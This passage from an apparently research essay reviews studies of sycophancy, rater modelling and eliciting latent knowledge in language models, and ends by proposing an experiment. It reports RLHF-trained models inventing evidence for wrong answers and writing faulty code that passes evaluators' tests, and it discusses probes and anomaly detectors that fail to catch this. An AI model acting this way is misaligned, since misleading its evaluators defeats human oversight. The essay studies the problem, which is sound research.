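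The experiments also vary the user's opinion in the prompt, but the user is often not the person whose judgement shaped the training. A hired annotator may never express a view in the conversation. When companies train on users' reactions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the user and the rater are the same person, but people express only a small part of what they believe in one message. To test the raters' influence, researchers would have to change the raters and retrain the model.

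The distinction also matters inside the network, because opinion heads carry something the user wrote, while a past rater's belief appears nowhere in the prompt. If the model learned that belief in training, it is stored in the weights, perhaps in the same layers as facts, and silencing the opinion heads would not remove it.

Steering vectors might affect more than deference if, as Panickssery proposed, they control how much a model relies on what people believe. But in later tests they had a small effect on questions without a stated view, and that effect has other possible explanations.

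Another difficulty is that the standard for a correct answer comes from people, or from models trained on people's judgements. This hardly matters for arithmetic and well-documented facts. But if the researchers shared the raters' mistake about the ball, they would mark 5 cents as an error, and the rater-based model would look like the truthful one.

As one remedy, Christiano and colleagues consider taking labels from someone who knows more than the observer, such as the person who planned the camera tampering. This penalises a model that simulates the observer but not one that simulates a better-informed person, so the problem returns on questions that nobody involved can answer.

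### Models trained to convince an evaluator

If models learn to satisfy raters in general, training them on approval should be able to raise approval without raising accuracy, even when no user states an opinion. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in another it wrote a program.

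For the passages, the reward came from two models trained on human judgements, one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's assessments of arguments on this task. For the programs, Wen and colleagues rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program.

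| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues found that training with a flawed reward hardly improved the models' accuracy. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often, so the effect seems to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

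This looks like rater modelling without a visible user, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reports serious problems in the code for the passage task. The code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model could rarely work out the right answer. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they couldn't check the answers against it. Training could therefore teach the model little except how to sound right.

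In a rerun of the general-reward version, both the model and the reward model had the full passage. The rerun also used a newer Llama model, which could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When the text was cut again but the other changes were kept, the model did little better than guessing, so most of the gain seems to come from having the full passage.

This weakens the original result a good deal, because a model that couldn't read the relevant passage wasn't hiding the answer. Still, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people, so they haven't ruled out that the model became more convincing when wrong even as it became right more often. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how often standard training leads models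 to do so.

The best test of the argument that removing deference would leave a truthful model would be a case where the model has the full passage and its judge doesn't, because the model could then identify the correct answer and still get a higher reward for giving another. Neither study covers this case. In the original set-up, both the model and the judge lacked the information, and in the corrected one, both had it.

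Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's activations. Their probe worked almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger, but did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. That model may not have represented its programs as wrong. The probe may also have measured the wrong thing, because it was based on the contrast between answering "yes" and "no" to whether the assistant is a helpful AI. In either case, a method that detects deliberately trained deception may miss errors that training rewarded by accident.

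### Models with planted errors

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on 12 sets of questions so that the models learned both the truth and a person's mistakes. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a simple wrong rule when it contained the name Bob. One such rule was that a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

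They trained linear probes only on prompts with Alice, then tested them on prompts with Bob. The probes usually kept reporting the truth while the model's own answers followed Bob's rule. Mallen and colleagues measured this as

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC of the probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}},$$

where the floor comes from a probe that has learned Bob's answers and the ceiling from one that has learned the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When the probe saw only easy questions in training and faced hard ones in the test, it reached an average AUROC of 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, which is about three-quarters of the gap. Middle layers worked best. In later layers, the probes were more likely to follow what the model was about to say.

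So a model can reproduce somebody's errors and still represent the truth internally. This is encouraging for the premise that knowledge survives, but the conditions were favourable. Half of the training required correct answers, so training favoured keeping the truth available. Ordinary approval training has no equivalent of Alice to require correct answers to the questions that raters get wrong. Bob's name also appears in the prompt, which makes him more like a user with known opinions than a rater, who is absent from the prompt. Finally, recovering the truth took a probe trained on correct labels, because the model itself still gave Bob's answer.

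One failure in the fine-tuning supports the hopeful view. Bob was supposed to treat the largest city in a region as its capital, but the models barely learned this error, and the floor (0.89) was close to the ceiling (0.93). Perhaps their factual knowledge of the capitals was too strong for the wrong labels to have much effect. However, this was light fine-tuning of a small set of added weights. Heavier training may make the truth somewhat harder to recover, since the best method recovered an average of 76% of the gap across the datasets after light fine-tuning, but 69% when Mallen and colleagues trained all the weights.

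They also tested whether unusual activations could be used to detect when a model had stopped tracking the truth. Using only Alice's easy questions as a reference, the best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The detectors did worse on datasets where the models hadn't learned Bob's errors well, so they weren't responding only to his name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many more kinds of detector and got good results on some tasks, but no detector worked across all models and tasks.

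Later work is less encouraging about finding the truth when nobody can correctly label the hard questions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that either use no labels or learn from much easier questions. They gave base Llama models pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems. The methods became worse at identifying the correct solution when the prompt added that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. With politicians' statements, most methods picked up political leaning more readily than accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

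None of the methods was reliable, and combining them helped only partly. This matters because reading the truth from activations is the natural fallback if the model's answers still follow its raters' views. Searching the activations for the truth can instead find what somebody in the prompt believes, even in a model never trained on human ratings.

### What typical training can tell us

A defender of the removable-layer argument can reply that these are possibilities, while developers need to know what usually happens. On most questions the raters are right, or at least not predictably wrong, and on those questions a model can easily learn the truth.

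The effect of rater errors on training depends on whether a model can predict them. Suppose that raters mark 20% of answers wrongly at random. Always giving the true answer then matches their judgement 80% of the time, and no strategy can do better because the errors are unpredictable. If the errors instead fall on a recognisable 20% of questions, a model that learns them can match the raters every time, while a truthful model still matches them only 80% of the time. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* makes a similar distinction. It says that pretrained knowledge may help a model correct scattered errors in its feedback, but that a simple, systematic error, such as sycophancy, is an attractive pattern to fit.

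Firm knowledge should also offer some protection. Suppose that, in Shapira and colleagues' formula, answers with a misconception get three times the weight of correct ones. A model that repeated the misconception half the time before training would repeat it 75% of the time afterwards, but one that started at 1% would only reach about 3%. Much stronger optimisation would overcome this protection. If the weight ratio were 1,000, the second model would repeat the misconception 91% of the time.

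A model can become more accurate than a weaker "supervisor" model that labels its training data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports results for 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. On average, the stronger model started out less accurate than its supervisor but surpassed it after training on the supervisor's labels, though it remained less accurate than a version trained on correct labels. Because the supervisor is a language model, its mistakes may be less systematic than those of people who share a misconception.

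Ordinary human supervision can fail to get a model to use all of its knowledge, even when no user has stated an opinion. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task on which five annotators were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. The model reached 80% with labels generated without human supervision, the same as with correct labels. Neither prompting with the human labels nor the developer's chat training drew out all of this ability. This doesn't show that the chat version was predicting its raters, because its training may never have covered this task.

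Evidence of this kind should raise confidence in the third premise for questions that raters can check. It is much less informative about questions they can't check, which is why Christiano and colleagues focus on the worst case. They worry that a method that depends on people being able to catch a model's mistakes could work well until models surpass people in some important area, and then fail with little warning.

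In the worst case, even a direct search could miss a rater model that exists. Some entrants to the ELK prize contest proposed finding a human simulator by checking whether its internal activity helps to predict what people believe. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* answers that training could produce a scrambled simulator that does the same job but is useless for any other prediction about people. But the sycophancy experiments give no sign that ordinary training scrambles anything this way, and without training pressure to hide it, a rater model would probably be easier to find.

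### An experiment with raters who are wrong

The closest existing test changes the evaluator instead of the user. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, using prompts that described how suggestible the evaluator was. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing, with $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5. After training, the test prompts described the evaluator as not suggestible at all, a level that never appeared in training.

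The trained model endorsed wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to use the description well, while in the other three it stayed sycophantic. So a model can learn to adjust its answers to its evaluator, and describing a better evaluator can then make it more accurate. But whenever $s$ was below 1, truthful answers earned more reward than agreement. Raters who share a misconception never reward the truth about it, and the prompt doesn't describe them.

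An experiment on the removable-layer argument would need hidden raters with a consistent error. Bob's rule about hemispheres would do:

1. Take a base model that knows which hemisphere cities are in. Train it on the approval of simulated raters who think that every city east of Greenwich is northern and every other city southern. Use cities from only half of the world's countries, and don't mention the raters in the prompt.
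2. In the same training, include arithmetic questions on which the raters know the answer but reward agreement with the user. This should teach the model to defer.
3. Train a second copy in the same way, but with raters who are right about hemispheres.
4. Find the deference component using only the arithmetic questions. Remove it from both copies, and check that users' opinions no longer change their arithmetic.
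5. Before and after the removal, ask both copies about cities in the other half of the countries, without stating an opinion.

If Australia is among the countries kept out of training, Sydney is a useful test because it lies east of Greenwich and south of the equator, where the raters' rule gives the wrong answer. Lima wouldn't work as a test because the rule happens to give the right answer there. The table shows how one could interpret the first copy's answers about Sydney, assuming the removal doesn't change the second copy's answers.

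| Before the removal | After the removal | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | Southern | One component carries both deference to users and the raters' error |
| Northern | Northern | The raters' error survives without deference |
| Southern | Southern | The model hasn't extended the raters' error to new countries |

If the model still answers "Northern" after the removal, training may have changed what it represents as true. Related questions would help check this. A model that places Sydney in the Northern Hemisphere but still gives January as a summer month there has probably kept the correct information and is outputting the raters' answer anyway. A probe trained on the base model's activations could provide further evidence.

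Nobody seems to have run this experiment, although most of its parts exist. It would be worth repeating with different amounts of training, since strong pressure from raters may override firm knowledge that weak pressure leaves intact. Researchers could also vary how many topics the raters get wrong. A model might memorise one odd rule about cities as an isolated fact, but if its raters were wrong in the same way about many subjects, learning to predict them would be rewarded more often.
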